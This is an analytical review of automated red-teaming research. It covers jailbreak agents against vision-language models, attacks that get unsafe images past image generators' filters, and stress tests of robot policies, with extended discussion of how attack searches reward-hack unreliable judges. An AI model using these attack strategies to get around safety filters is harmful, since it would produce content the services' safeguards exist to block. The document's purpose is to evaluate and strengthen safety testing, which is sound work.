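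Chen and colleagues compared the judge, GPT-4o, with people experienced in adversarial testing, who used the same rubric to score 50 replies from StrongREJECT and 50 from the EU AI Act test. GPT-4o's scores matched theirs exactly for 86 per cent of the StrongREJECT replies and 82 per cent of the EU AI Act replies. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show how often GPT-4o overrated harmless replies. Most of the replies ARMS elicited received the top score, so even a judge that always gave the top score might have agreed with people fairly often.

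When Chen and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o with o3-mini as the judge, the agent's success rate against GPT-4o on the EU AI Act test rose from 77 to 100 per cent. They suggest that o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, gave the agent better guidance. O3-mini may also have been easier for the agent to satisfy. When both judges scored replies from Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same test, they gave the top score to 77 and 79 per cent, so o3-mini wasn't simply more generous, and its effect appeared when it guided the search. Separating the two explanations would require letting o3-mini steer the attacks and then having people, or a judge that took no part in the search, score the final replies.

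*TreeTeaming* checked its judge, Llama Guard 3, against three people who labelled 200 replies. The three agreed closely with one another (a kappa of 0.81), and the judge matched their majority view on 91 per cent of the replies. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead gave success rates within about two percentage points of the originals. TRUST-VLM counts an attack as successful if either of two judges flags the reply. This catches harm that one judge misses, but it also produces more false alarms. If each judge independently flagged 5 per cent of harmless replies, together they would flag nearly 10 per cent.

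*FERRET* reports the largest human check. Experts trained on the policies read 1,000 of its conversations with Llama 4 Maverick, one expert per conversation, and found violations in 27.4 per cent. Llama Guard, the automated judge, had found them in 21.7 per cent of the full set. The researchers say that this "aligns with our automated results", and it suggests that the judge wasn't inflating the overall rate. But the rates could be this close even if the experts and the judge objected to mostly different conversations.

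A smaller check is more concerning. When FERRET was limited to a single turn, Llama Guard classified 13.7 per cent of its attacks as successful, but people who read 250 of them found violations in only 6 per cent. For FLIRT, the figures were 12.8 and 4.8 per cent. FERRET did better by both measures, although the human difference was only three conversations. But Llama Guard's rate was too low for full conversations and more than twice the human rate for single messages. Longer conversations raised the success rate by about eight points according to Llama Guard and about 21 points by human count.

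### Where the strategies came from

ARMS began with manual work, although Chen and colleagues criticise earlier methods for relying on manual engineering. Experts first attacked several vision-language models by hand and sorted the successful attacks into the five families. The researchers then designed 11 of the 17 algorithms themselves and adapted the other six from published papers. Two of those 11 worked best on their own, with success rates of 49 and 34 per cent against Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

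Chen and colleagues tried every algorithm on every StrongREJECT request and kept the best result for each, which gave a score of 84 per cent. ARMS scored 95 per cent on the same requests. The extra 11 points came from combining and revising the algorithms, though ARMS could also revise an attack repeatedly after seeing the target's replies. Trying every human strategy was therefore enough to get most of the result, and the agent's main contribution may have been to apply those strategies quickly to hundreds of new goals.

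*TreeTeaming* makes a better case for automatic invention. It grows a tree of attack strategies from a single example, and by one measure its 15 strategies were 7 per cent more varied than a collection of 15 published methods. The researchers also took a pattern from the tree, which distracts the target from the harmful request, and added it to an older human-designed attack, raising that attack's success on GPT-4o from 3 to 87.5 per cent. The program still relied on 11 image-editing tools that people had chosen, and the language model that proposed the strategies may have been trained on descriptions of published attacks.

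In all these systems, people also define what counts as a failure, through a policy, a rubric or a list of harmful questions. An agent can find a new way to make a model break a rule on fraud, but the judge won't give a high score to a failure that no rule mentions, so the agent tries other attacks instead.

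## Image generators and the choice of judge

When the target is an image generator, the judge has to decide whether a picture breaks a rule. This is harder with commercial services because their safeguards make real violations rare. A service such as DALL·E 3 checks the written request before generating an image and checks the image before returning it, and developers also train the generators to avoid forbidden content.

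Researchers have nevertheless published high success rates for automatic attacks on these services. *Automated Red Teaming for Text-to-Image Models through Feedback-Guided Prompt Iteration* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes FGPI, in which a vision-language model analyses each prompt and the resulting image, then rewrites the prompt. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* (2025) describes RPG-RT, which uses feedback from earlier attempts to train a language model to write better attacks. The published success rates on DALL·E 3 were 86 per cent for FGPI and 31 per cent for RPG-RT.

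In *RISE* (September 2026), Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues re-tested these and other methods using a judge they had checked against human judgments, and most of the methods' success disappeared. They then used the same judge to guide their own attack. They work for White Circle, an AI security company, and had an interest in their method beating the others.

### Checking the judges against people

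Members of the research team labelled about 1,300 images from several generators as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation. Only explicit violations counted as failures. Most of the comparisons concern female nudity, because every service forbids it and people agree about it more than about other kinds of content. Agreement between labellers (Fleiss's kappa) was 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity, depending on the generator, but only 0.24 to 0.38 for graphic violence, self-injury, suicide and hate, so even the human labels are uncertain for those categories.

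The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model from Google. The researchers gave it strict written criteria for each category. They revised the criteria during trial runs after seeing harmless images get high scores, then froze them before the reported comparisons. Gemini scored each image from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.7 counted as a violation. The human labellers had only minimal instructions, so some of their disagreements with Gemini may come from different standards.

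Precision is the share of flagged images that really are violations. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of violations that the judge flags. The table gives the precision and recall, in per cent, of Gemini and four judges used in earlier studies in detecting nudity. Google makes the Nano Banana generators, and OpenAI makes GPT-Image-2.

| Generator | Gemini | CLIP-NSFW | InternVL2 | NudeNet | Q16-CLIP |
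|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro 1 | 51 / 73 | 23 / 27 | 19 / 88 | 60 / 12 | 16 / 81 |
| DALL·E 3 | 67 / 70 | 25 / 11 | 35 / 79 | 67 / 8 | 27 / 57 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 68 / 71 | 63 / 57 | 33 / 95 | 71 / 24 | 80 / 19 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 56 / 91 | 28 / 77 | 29 / 95 | 17 / 5 | 22 / 9 |

The DALL·E 3 set had 189 images, of which people judged 53 to be explicit. The percentages imply that NudeNet flagged about six images, four of them among the 53. InternVL2 found about 42 of the 53, but also flagged about 78 images that people didn't consider explicit. Gemini found about 37 and wrongly flagged 18. It was the best judge overall, but a third of its flags were wrong and it missed nearly a third of the explicit images.

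The older judges did much better on Leonardo.ai, a service that was easier to attack. CLIP-NSFW had a precision of 70 per cent and a recall of 95 per cent there, so a researcher who checked it only on Leonardo.ai might reasonably have trusted it, but its recall on DALL·E 3 was 11 per cent. One possible reason is that a well-guarded service outputs only the violations its own filter missed, and a classifier similar to that filter would probably miss them too.

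On a set of 582 images, raising Gemini's threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 increased its precision from 70 to 95 per cent but cut its recall from 84 to 39 per cent. The lower threshold makes sense when searching for rare violations if people check the results afterwards, because they can discard the false alarms. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were unsuitable at any threshold because refusals or errors left around 40 per cent of the images without a score.

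### Rare failures and false alarms

A judge that is right about most images can still produce a misleading success rate. Suppose 2 per cent of an attack's images are real violations, and the judge has a true positive rate of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 0.05. Out of 1,000 images, 20 are violations, and the judge flags 14 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 harmless images. The measured success rate is 6.3 per cent, but only 14 of the 63 flagged images, about one in five, are violations.

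Now suppose a better attack doubles the true rate to 4 per cent. The judge would flag 28 violations and 48 harmless images, for a measured rate of 7.6 per cent. The doubling would look like a small improvement, which a researcher could easily mistake for noise.

The tester can correct the 6.3 per cent using the judge's error rates, but when failures are this rare, a small error in the false positive rate changes the result a lot. If the tester took that rate to be 0.06 instead of 0.05, the corrected estimate would be 0.5 per cent instead of 2 per cent. At 0.04, it would be 3.5 per cent. Having people review every flagged image avoids this problem but doesn't recover the violations that the judge missed.

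### How an attack learns to satisfy a faulty judge

An attack that learns from the judge's scores can raise the judge's false positive rate, which has so far been treated as fixed.

A program trained to get high scores from a classifier can learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a nudity classifier might mistake pictures of sand dunes for bare skin. When the program tries hundreds of prompts on a well-guarded generator, the service blocks the explicit ones, which score zero, but a few pictures of dunes get through and score 0.9. Training makes the program more likely to write prompts like its highest-scoring ones, so the next round produces more dunes. After enough rounds, almost every image shows a dune and the measured success rate is close to 100 per cent.

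Strict filters make reward hacking more likely because they remove the real violations that the program could have learned from, leaving the judge's mistakes as the main source of reward. A tester who had measured the classifier's false positive rate on ordinary photographs might have found a rate of 1 per cent and would not have foreseen what happened in the attack. Calibration therefore needs images from the attack itself. Kharlapenko and colleagues took their labelled images from several stages of their attack and from different generators.

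*A Coin Flip for Safety* distinguishes two ways attacks on text models exploit judges. Some attacks use the judge's score to improve the next attempt, as in the dune example. Others, such as Best-of-N, only accumulate false alarms over many attempts. Neither kind has to be designed to fool the judge.

To see how much this had affected earlier methods, Kharlapenko and colleagues ran three of them with their original judges or similar ones, then had Gemini score the same outputs.

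- Curiosity-driven red-teaming, a 2024 method that trains a prompt writer, fell from 100 to 0 per cent.
- A reconstruction of FGPI fell from 73.3 to 6.7 per cent.
- RPG-RT, on DALL·E 3, fell from 52 to 0.3 per cent.

These drops are not directly comparable because their denominators differ. Both FGPI figures count prompts, with 55 of 75 succeeding before rescoring and five of 75 after. For RPG-RT, the 52 per cent is 17 out of 33 prompts, while the 0.3 per cent is three out of 990 attempts to get an image. Those three images came from at most three prompts, so the rescored rate per prompt was at most 9 per cent. The drop is still large, but much smaller than it appears from the two published percentages.

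Faulty judges don't explain every gap between published and re-tested results. The researchers also reproduced three other attacks (SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt), which succeeded 92 to 100 per cent of the time on open generators, close to their published rates. On DALL·E 3, all three had a success rate of zero, even when measured with their own judges. DALL·E 3's defences may have improved since some of the earlier tests. The reconstructed attacks may also be weaker than the originals, especially FGPI, whose code and training data were not available.

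### A better judge and a stricter filter

The attacks succeeded more often when Kharlapenko and colleagues retrained them with a better judge, using Gemini's scores as the reward, as would be expected if the faulty judge had rewarded the wrong things. On a test set-up with permissive moderation, the success rate rose from 0 to 13.0 per cent of images for curiosity-driven red-teaming and from 2.9 to 8.3 per cent for FGPI. RPG-RT rose from 0.3 to 1.7 per cent on DALL·E 3. Training with the original kind of reward had barely improved FGPI, whose prompt writer scored 2.5 per cent before any training.

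The test combined an open image generator with a moderation classifier from OpenAI. The researchers made the moderation stricter by lowering the score at which the classifier blocked a request or an image, and left the generator unchanged. The retrained versions of FGPI and curiosity-driven red-teaming then both fell to 0 per cent.

For FGPI, that meant no successes in 375 attempts. If the attempts were independent, this result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.8 per cent, so the attack may still work occasionally. But nearly all of its improvement had disappeared.

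Training directly against the strict moderation didn't work either. In 1,550 attempts, FGPI obtained only three images that Gemini classified as violations, too few to learn from. It had obtained 51 in 1,444 attempts with permissive moderation.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that their adversarial images failed to transfer between models. Here the attacks failed to transfer even though the generator was the same and only the filter had changed. A high success rate on an open generator without strong moderation is therefore poor evidence of how often attacks would succeed on a commercial service, even with a perfect judge.

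RPG-RT can begin training without any successes, but it depended on the human-written examples it started from. Its successful prompts mostly repeated or recombined parts of those examples, and it had no successes when the researchers replaced them with simpler ones.

### Searching for strategies

Much like TreeTeaming, the new attack, also called RISE, searches for general strategies instead of improving one prompt at a time. A language model, modified so that it doesn't refuse, writes a strategy in plain language, then uses it to write prompts for a few short scenes. The program sends each prompt to the generator three times, and Gemini scores the images. The language model reads the scores and Gemini's reasons, then revises the strategy. Several groups of strategies develop separately and occasionally exchange members, which helps keep the search from settling on one idea.

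RISE rates a strategy by its three best prompts instead of the average of all its prompts. Suppose one strategy's ten prompts score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and seven zeros, while another's all score 0.3. The second has the higher average, 0.30 against 0.24, but has never produced a violation. The first has produced three images worth studying, and its top-three score is higher, 0.8 against 0.3. In a small trial, rating strategies by their average instead cut the success rate from 2.9 to 0.9 per cent.

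This rule has a drawback, because the highest scores include some of the judge's worst mistakes. For the main nudity results, the researchers therefore counted only violations that people had confirmed.

Each search could generate up to 2,500 images. On the three main services, the program then stopped revising and generated another 1,500 images using the five best strategies. A prompt succeeded if at least one of its three images did. The table gives the percentage of prompts that succeeded.

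| Service | Stage | Gemini's count | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | Search | 11.8 | 5.2 |
| DALL·E 3 | Best strategies | 24.4 | 13.3 |
| Nano Banana 2 | Search | 10.3 | 5.7 |
| Nano Banana 2 | Best strategies | 15.8 | 9.5 |
| GPT-Image-2 | Search | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| GPT-Image-2 | Best strategies | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| Leonardo.ai | Search | 46.1 | 40.1 |

The highest reported success rate, up to 13 per cent, is for the best strategies on DALL·E 3, the oldest of the three main targets. The rate on GPT-Image-2 was about a quarter of that. Members of the research team confirmed between 44 and 66 per cent of the prompts that Gemini had counted as successes on the main services, so the calibrated judge was still wrong about a large share of them. Labels from outsiders would make the results more convincing.

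RISE's success rates are percentages of prompts, while the earlier methods' rates after retraining are percentages of images, so they must be converted before they can be compared. With Gemini as judge, RISE succeeded on 24.4 per cent of prompts on DALL·E 3. A prompt succeeded if at least one of its three images did, so at least 8 per cent of the images succeeded. That is well above RPG-RT's 1.7 per cent with the same judge, although RISE's figure comes after a separate search of 2,500 images.

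Kharlapenko and colleagues say that the only human input was the criteria and a few one-sentence scenes, but their trials suggest that other human guidance mattered too. When they replaced the starting strategy with a minimal instruction and removed the advice on what kinds of strategy to explore, the success rate on the strict test set-up fell from 3.7 to 0.3 per cent.

Success was often higher for other kinds of harm. For most of these, the researchers didn't review every flagged image. They multiplied Gemini's rate by its precision on a labelled sample, which removes the expected false alarms but doesn't add violations that Gemini missed. This reduced the rate from 54.9 to 20.9 per cent for graphic violence on Nano Banana 2, and from 69.9 to 32.9 per cent for hateful images on DALL·E 3. Some of the adjustments are rough because they depend on 30 flagged images labelled by one person.

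### A toxicity score checked by another classifier

Other recent work still optimises an automatic score without comparing it with human labels. *STARE* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to attack the vision-language model LLaVA. The program takes the opening of a sentence, edits it and generates an image to go with it. LLaVA then continues the sentence. The text classifier Detoxify scores the continuation for six kinds of toxicity, such as threats and insults, and the program uses the score to improve both the editing and the image generator. The program needs white-box access to the image generator to train it, but only black-box access to LLaVA.

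An attack counted as successful if Detoxify scored the continuation above 0.5 for any of the six kinds of toxicity. STARE succeeded in 31.4 per cent of attacks, compared with 18.6 per cent for ART, the best of the earlier methods. Editing the text and training the image generator both contributed to STARE's success rate, which fell to 25.6 per cent without the edits and 22.0 per cent without the training.

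To check these results, Mao and colleagues rescored the continuations with Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google. They report no human labels. The success rates, in per cent, were as follows.

| Method | Detoxify | Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Text with an ordinary generated image | 11.2 | 8.4 |
| PGJ | 14.9 | 11.3 |
| ART | 18.6 | 18.0 |
| STARE | 31.4 | 24.6 |

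STARE's lead over ART shrank from about 13 points to 7. This could be a sign of reward hacking, with STARE having learned to exploit some of Detoxify's mistakes, but the evidence isn't clear, because the rates for PGJ and ordinary images, which weren't optimised against Detoxify, also fell by about a quarter, slightly more than STARE's. STARE still came first, which suggests that its advantage doesn't depend entirely on one classifier. However, two text classifiers could make the same mistakes, and their agreement doesn't show that people would find the continuations toxic.

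The paper also reports when toxic content enters an image. The generator turns random noise into a picture over 40 steps, fixing the general scene before the details. When the researchers disabled the updates in the early steps, toxicity aimed at people's identity fell by 62 per cent and threats by 58 per cent, while insults barely changed. Disabling the late steps cut obscenity and insults by about a third but had little effect on identity-based toxicity or threats. These results could help developers decide when to intervene, if Detoxify can reliably distinguish threats from insults.

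### A competition with human judges

*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition, begun in 2023, that used people both to write the attacks and to judge the results. Participants had to find innocent-looking prompts that produce unsafe images. The aim was to expose failures that a prompt filter would miss, such as when a prompt for a harmless red liquid produces an image that looks like blood.

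A participant typed a prompt and saw up to 12 images from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, without knowing which model made which image. If an image was harmful, the participant could submit it with a description of the attack, the type of harm and any group it targeted. Five professional raters then judged each submission. The participant earned a fifth of a point for every rater who called the prompt safe and the image unsafe, with a bonus for variety.

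In the first round, 214 people tried at least one prompt and 88 submitted a total of 1,518 pairs of prompts and images. One person contributed more than a third of the pairs. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) reports a later total of 6,105 prompts over four rounds, or 3,748 without duplicates.

The human raters took just over five minutes per item on average, so rating every submission five times would have required more than 630 hours. Their ratings let Quaye and colleagues measure how well automatic safety labels matched human ones on attacks that people had invented.

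A combination of Google's own image classifiers, which the researchers could not release, missed about 14 per cent of the images that the raters considered unsafe, or 9.9 per cent of all the images. The classifiers found 99.5 per cent of the sexual images but only 58.8 per cent of the violent ones. An open-source checker that comes with Stable Diffusion found only 40 per cent of the unsafe images, partly because its developers had designed it mainly for sexual content.

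Classifiers that read only the prompts did worse, missing about 69 per cent of those that the raters considered unsafe. The raters saw each prompt with its image, which may have made them more likely to call the prompt unsafe.

Participants and raters also disagreed, most of all about which groups an image affected. Among the types of harm, they disagreed most about stereotypes. Participants labelled 407 of their images as showing stereotypes or bias. At least one of the five raters agreed on the type of harm for no more than 150 of these images, and three or more raters agreed for only three. Quaye and colleagues suspect that people's backgrounds affect what they recognise as a stereotype, and they note that the raters were probably less diverse than the participants. A judge calibrated against the majority view of these raters would pass nearly all the images that participants had reported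 as stereotypes.

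## Robot failures predicted from edited images

Judging a robot is usually easier than judging a picture, because anyone watching can see whether it completed a task such as picking up a cup. But it is hard to run enough attempts, because someone has to arrange each scene, supervise the robot and reset the scene afterwards, and some tests would endanger the robot or people nearby.

If a robot succeeds half the time, 20 attempts are enough to estimate its success rate to within about 22 percentage points. Getting within five points takes about 385 attempts, so comparing two policies in twelve conditions with that precision would take more than 9,000. *AnyRank* (2026) reports that on one task, 50 attempts per policy weren't enough to tell two policies apart.

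*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboART, a Google DeepMind program that predicts how much a change of scene will reduce a camera-guided policy's performance, without running the robot in the new scene. RoboART needs photographs from ordinary operation, the policy's usual success rate and white-box access to the policy.

### From an edited photograph to a success rate

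The experiments used a robot arm that picks up small objects from a pink mat, guided by one camera overhead and another on its wrist. RoboART starts with photographs these cameras took at the beginning of ordinary attempts. The tester lists changes to try, such as blue lighting, a higher table or a person standing nearby.

For each change, an image generator edits the photographs according to a written instruction. It makes four versions of each photograph, and a vision-language model picks the most faithful one or rejects all four. The researchers used 100 edited images per change.

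The program then shows each edited image to the policy and records the policy's internal representation of it, a list of numbers that the policy computes before choosing a movement. It measures how far this list is from the nearest one for an ordinary training image:

s(o) = minᵢ [1 − cos(φ(o), φ(oᵢ))]

Here o is the edited image, oᵢ is an ordinary image, φ gives the policy's representation and cos is the cosine similarity. The experiments averaged the distances to the five or ten nearest images instead of using only the closest. If the distance exceeds a threshold τ, the program flags the image as an anomaly. The anomaly rate and the prediction are:

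α = (number of edited images with s(o) > τ) / (number of edited images)

predicted success rate = 1 − α

To set the threshold τ, the program scores ordinary images that the policy didn't see in training. It chooses τ so that the share of these images it flags roughly equals the policy's usual failure rate. A statistical method called conformal prediction makes a small correction for the limited number of images.

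Suppose each representation has only two numbers, and two training images are represented as (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). An edited image at (0.6, 0.8) has cosine similarities of 0.6 and 0.96 with them, so its distances are 0.4 and 0.04, and its score is the smaller distance, 0.04. An edited image at (0, 1) has distances of 1 and 0.4, so it scores 0.4.

Suppose the policy usually succeeds 70 per cent of the time, and ten ordinary images score between 0.01 and 0.15, with three above 0.1. A threshold of 0.1 flags those three, which matches the policy's 30 per cent failure rate. At this threshold, the first edited image passes but the second is flagged. If the program flags 80 of 100 images of a higher table, the predicted success rate is 20 per cent.

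The three flagged ordinary images don't necessarily come from failed attempts. The threshold only makes the number of flagged images match the number of failed attempts in normal conditions. It is a hypothesis that the two numbers will also match when the scene changes.

### Predictions against physical trials

Majumdar and colleagues tested this hypothesis in more than 500 trials on the real robot. They used two diffusion policies, which produce a movement by refining random numbers step by step. The plain policy controlled the arm throughout, while the hybrid policy left the longer reaches to a conventional motion planner. Both succeeded about 65 per cent of the time in normal conditions.

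The researchers ran each policy at least 20 times in each of twelve conditions: three colours of light, three colours of mat, four added objects, a person close to the table and a different table height. The table compares RoboART's predictions with the results. The rank correlation measures how well RoboART ordered the conditions by difficulty.

| Images used for the prediction | Measure | Hybrid policy | Plain policy |
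|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | Rank correlation | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Edited | Mean gap between predicted and real success | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Real | Rank correlation | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Real | Mean gap between predicted and real success | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The most striking failure came from changing the table height by a few centimetres, which cut the policy's success rate from about 65 to about 10 per cent. A person's presence made almost no difference. One might expect the opposite, because the policy had learned from more than 3,000 demonstrations with objects in many positions. RoboART correctly predicted that the new height would do far more damage than the person.

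That prediction may have been right partly for the wrong reason. The researchers imitated the new height by enlarging the part of the image that showed the table, but their published editing instruction also changed the colour of the mat. Colour changes alone moderately harmed the hybrid policy, so the mat's new colour may account for some of the predicted drop.

With 100 images and 20 trials per condition, and success rates near 50 per cent, chance alone would produce a mean gap of about 0.10 even if the method were perfect, so a gap of 0.10 is about as small as this experiment could detect. The paper describes the gap of 0.19 as roughly within the noise too, but it is nearly twice what chance would produce. The predictions are therefore more useful for deciding which conditions to test first than whether a robot is reliable enough to use.

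The results also depended on how many ordinary images the program compared and how many neighbours it averaged. Across the settings the researchers tried, the hybrid policy's rank correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 and its mean gap from 0.10 to 0.23. The main result used settings that were among the best, and a tester could not have identified them without physical trials.

The researchers also tested the distance measure without the editing, using real photographs taken during the trials to make predictions. The hybrid policy's gap doubled to 0.20. The researchers note that they had only about 20 photographs per condition instead of 100, but by the same calculation as before, the smaller sample would raise a perfect method's gap only to about 0.13. The distance is therefore probably a less accurate predictor than it appeared with edited images.

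For the plain policy, the usual threshold flagged most of the real photographs. The researchers raised the threshold by assuming that the policy normally succeeded 80 per cent of the time instead of 65. Someone relying on predictions alone might not have noticed the problem.

### Retraining on the predicted weak spots

Majumdar and colleagues then used the predictions to improve the hybrid policy. They collected about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions that RoboART had ranked worst (blue light, the new table height and a blue mat) and trained the policy further on a mixture of old and new data. Its success rate in those conditions rose by a factor of two to seven. It also rose by a factor of two to five under the other colours of light and mat, where they had collected no new data.

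These multiples are large partly because the starting rates were low, since a rise from 10 to 20 per cent is a doubling. The researchers also compared the retrained policy only with the original one, so it isn't clear that the predicted weak spots were a better choice than any other three conditions.

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three vision-language-action models, which are robot policies built on vision-language models, in simulation. A program searched for scenes where a policy often failed but sometimes succeeded, using the policy's internal representations to keep the scenes varied. The policy then trained on its own successes in those scenes. Averaged over four sets of test scenes, its success rate was 7 to 12 percentage points higher than after the same kind of training on random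 variations.

The weakest condition isn't always the best place to collect data, however. In *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025) compared ways of choosing 100 new demonstrations for five simulated tasks. Collecting them all in the condition with the lowest success rate gave an average success rate of 58.5 per cent. Collecting them where the researchers estimated that extra data would help most gave 66.9 per cent. The estimates worked almost as well when the researchers replaced measured success with a similarity score from the policy's representations. This result supports the idea behind RoboART, although Majumdar worked on both papers.

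### How far to trust the distance

RoboART's proxy deserves more trust than most scores that guide attacks on language models and image generators. It comes from the target's own representations, so results don't have to transfer from a surrogate model. The researchers also checked it against physical outcomes, which leave less room for disagreement than human labels of pictures.

It also helps that RoboART scores a list of changes written by the tester, rather than searching for images with a large distance. A program that tried to maximise the distance might learn to produce strange editing faults that the policy had never seen, much as attacks on image generators learned to exploit their judges. Majumdar and colleagues suggest extending RoboART to explore more changes like those it predicts to be harmful. That could find more weaknesses, but it would also favour changes whose harm the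 program had overestimated, so the changes predicted to be most harmful would need physical checks.

Poor edits are a problem even without such a search. The edits for coloured light didn't change the shadows as real light would. The program also edited the overhead and wrist images separately, so an added object could have a different shape in each. The model that rejects bad edits wouldn't detect this mismatch, because it compares each image only with its original.

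RoboART can't detect changes that images don't show. If a full bottle looks the same as an empty one, RoboART would predict the same success rate for both, even if the robot dropped the full one. It also uses only the start of an attempt, so it can miss problems that develop later.

The method should also fail if a policy's representations don't track its performance. A policy might represent a blue mat very differently from a pink one and still pick up every object, in which case RoboART would predict too many failures. RoboART would make a more dangerous error if a small obstacle barely changed the policy's representation, because it would then predict success just before a collision. Retraining can change how a policy behaves, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that predictive tests may need to be validated again after each update.

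Even a perfect prediction of success would leave out some kinds of harm, because a robot can hit someone's hand on the way to picking up the right block and still complete its task.

### Predicting the whole attempt

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, a later Google DeepMind paper by Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), calls RoboART's use of the first frame a heuristic and simulates the whole attempt instead. It uses a world model, here a video generator trained to predict what the robot's cameras will see after each movement. The policy responds to the predicted images with a movement, the world model predicts the next images, and this continues for eight seconds. People then watch the video and decide whether the robot succeeded.

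The researchers checked the predictions with more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot. For one policy, they edited the starting image to add small or large toys, change the background or introduce an unfamiliar object to pick up. The world model correctly predicted that the toys would reduce the success rate the least and the unfamiliar object the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, though over only a few conditions, and the predicted rates were lower than the real ones.

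Video can also show why a policy fails. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the simulated robot reached for a more familiar banana instead. In one safety test, it touched a person's hand while grabbing a block. In another, it closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot did the same things. This confirms that these predicted failures are real but doesn't show how many others the world model missed.

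Other world models have done worse at predicting failures. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven of them with a conventional physics simulator on 60 pairs of similar scenes. In an earlier run, a policy's success rate had changed sharply between the two scenes in each pair. The world model underestimated the change in 95 per cent of comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees cut success from 100 per cent to zero, but four of the seven models predicted an increase, one predicted no change and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points.

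The same study found that a model can predict success rates roughly correctly while mispredicting how policies fail. The best of the seven had a correlation of 0.60 with the simulator on success rates, but only 0.05 on where in the task different policies failed. Two runs of the simulator had correlations of 0.94 and 0.90 with each other on these measures, so randomness doesn't explain the difference. On a real humanoid robot, one world model was the best of six at tracking which types of failure different policies made when sweeping up rubbish, but its correlation was negative for collecting clothes.

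*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a much better result for a world model designed to represent failures. The success rates it predicted for six policies had a 0.98 correlation with the rates in 90 matched real sessions. But the researchers gave the model each policy's sequence of actions, so it only had to predict what those actions would do. A tester using edited images also needs to know how the policy will react to a scene it hasn't encountered.

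One cause of the over-optimism may be that world models are trained on too few failures. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, altered the movements in successful demonstrations, ran them on a real arm to see which failed, and trained a world model on the results. For failed attempts to move a cup, 33 per cent of this model's predictions looked more like success than failure, compared with 90 per cent for a model trained further on successful demonstrations alone. The physical trials were therefore useful for correcting the predictor as well as checking it.

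### Shapes and hazards in a physics simulator

*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a physics simulator to search for small changes in an object's shape that make a robot fail. A simulator can represent contact and weight, which an edited photograph can't. For example, a changed USB plug twisted in the gripper as it met the socket. On a real arm, the shapes found in simulation cut the success rate from 90 per cent to as little as 22.5 per cent. One of the policies tested on the real arm received positions instead of camera images, so RoboART would have had no image to edit.

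In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for dangerous behaviour instead of failed tasks. After a vision-language-action model completes a task in simulation, their program adds one hazardous object near the path the robot took or the place where it grasped. If nothing unsafe happens, the program moves the object closer to where the gripper went and tries again, up to ten times. The instruction stays the same, and the task must remain possible. The simulator detects physical events such as collisions, so the method doesn't need a language model as judge.

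Across six models, the average attack success rate ranged from 65 to 95.5 per cent. More capable models were often more vulnerable; a robot that often fails to reach its target will also reach fewer hazards. OpenVLA completed 76.5 per cent of its ordinary tasks and behaved unsafely in 65 per cent of the attacks, while an improved version completed 97 per cent and behaved unsafely in 90.5 per cent.

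The hazardous scenes transferred between models much better than the adversarial images of Schaeffer and colleagues. Even before the program adjusted the object's position for a particular model, the scenes caused unsafe behaviour in 39 to 57 per cent of single attempts. Adjusting the position for one model raised the rate on others by about ten percentage points on average. A likely reason for the transfer is that different models take similar paths when they do the same task.

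For the physical check, the researchers placed a knife on the target object or cups in the robot's path and ran ten trials per task. The robot grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80 per cent of trials. It normally completed these tasks more than 90 per cent of the time. This shows that the kind of failure found in simulation also happens on real robots. It is weaker evidence for the simulated failure rates, because the researchers didn't compare predicted and real rates scene by scene, as Majumdar and colleagues did for their twelve conditions. The real rates are also imprecise, since nine unsafe outcomes in ten trials would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 55 per cent to nearly 100.

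Zhang and colleagues also trained a guard that monitors a policy's internal representations and stops the robot when they indicate danger. In simulation, it cut unsafe behaviour from 91 to 31 per cent on tasks like those it was trained on, and from 98 to 47 per cent on new ones. It also reduced success on harmless tasks by 4 and 10 percentage points respectively. The policy's representations therefore contain some information about physical danger. The guard learned to detect it from labelled examples of unsafe behaviour, whereas RoboART measures only how unfamiliar a scene is.

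## Turning human findings into repeatable tests

In most of the cases described so far, a program searched for new attacks. Developers of commercial models also use a simpler automatic test, in which they save attacks that people found by hand and rerun them on later versions. Ahmad and colleagues recommend this partly because repeating a saved test takes much less time and money than manual red-teaming.

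The testers' prompts become the inputs of the new test, and their judgements of the responses help define what counts as a failure. With DALL-E 3, for example, testers found ways to get misleading, sexual and self-harm images. OpenAI gave some of the testers' prompts to GPT-4 as examples, and GPT-4 wrote many more. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model that writes DALL-E 3's instructions had refused each request or rewritten it acceptably.

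This covered far more requests than the testers had written, but it checked only text, so it couldn't detect innocent-looking requests that produce unsafe pictures, the kind *Adversarial Nibbler* asked people to find.

### Testing GPT-4o's voice

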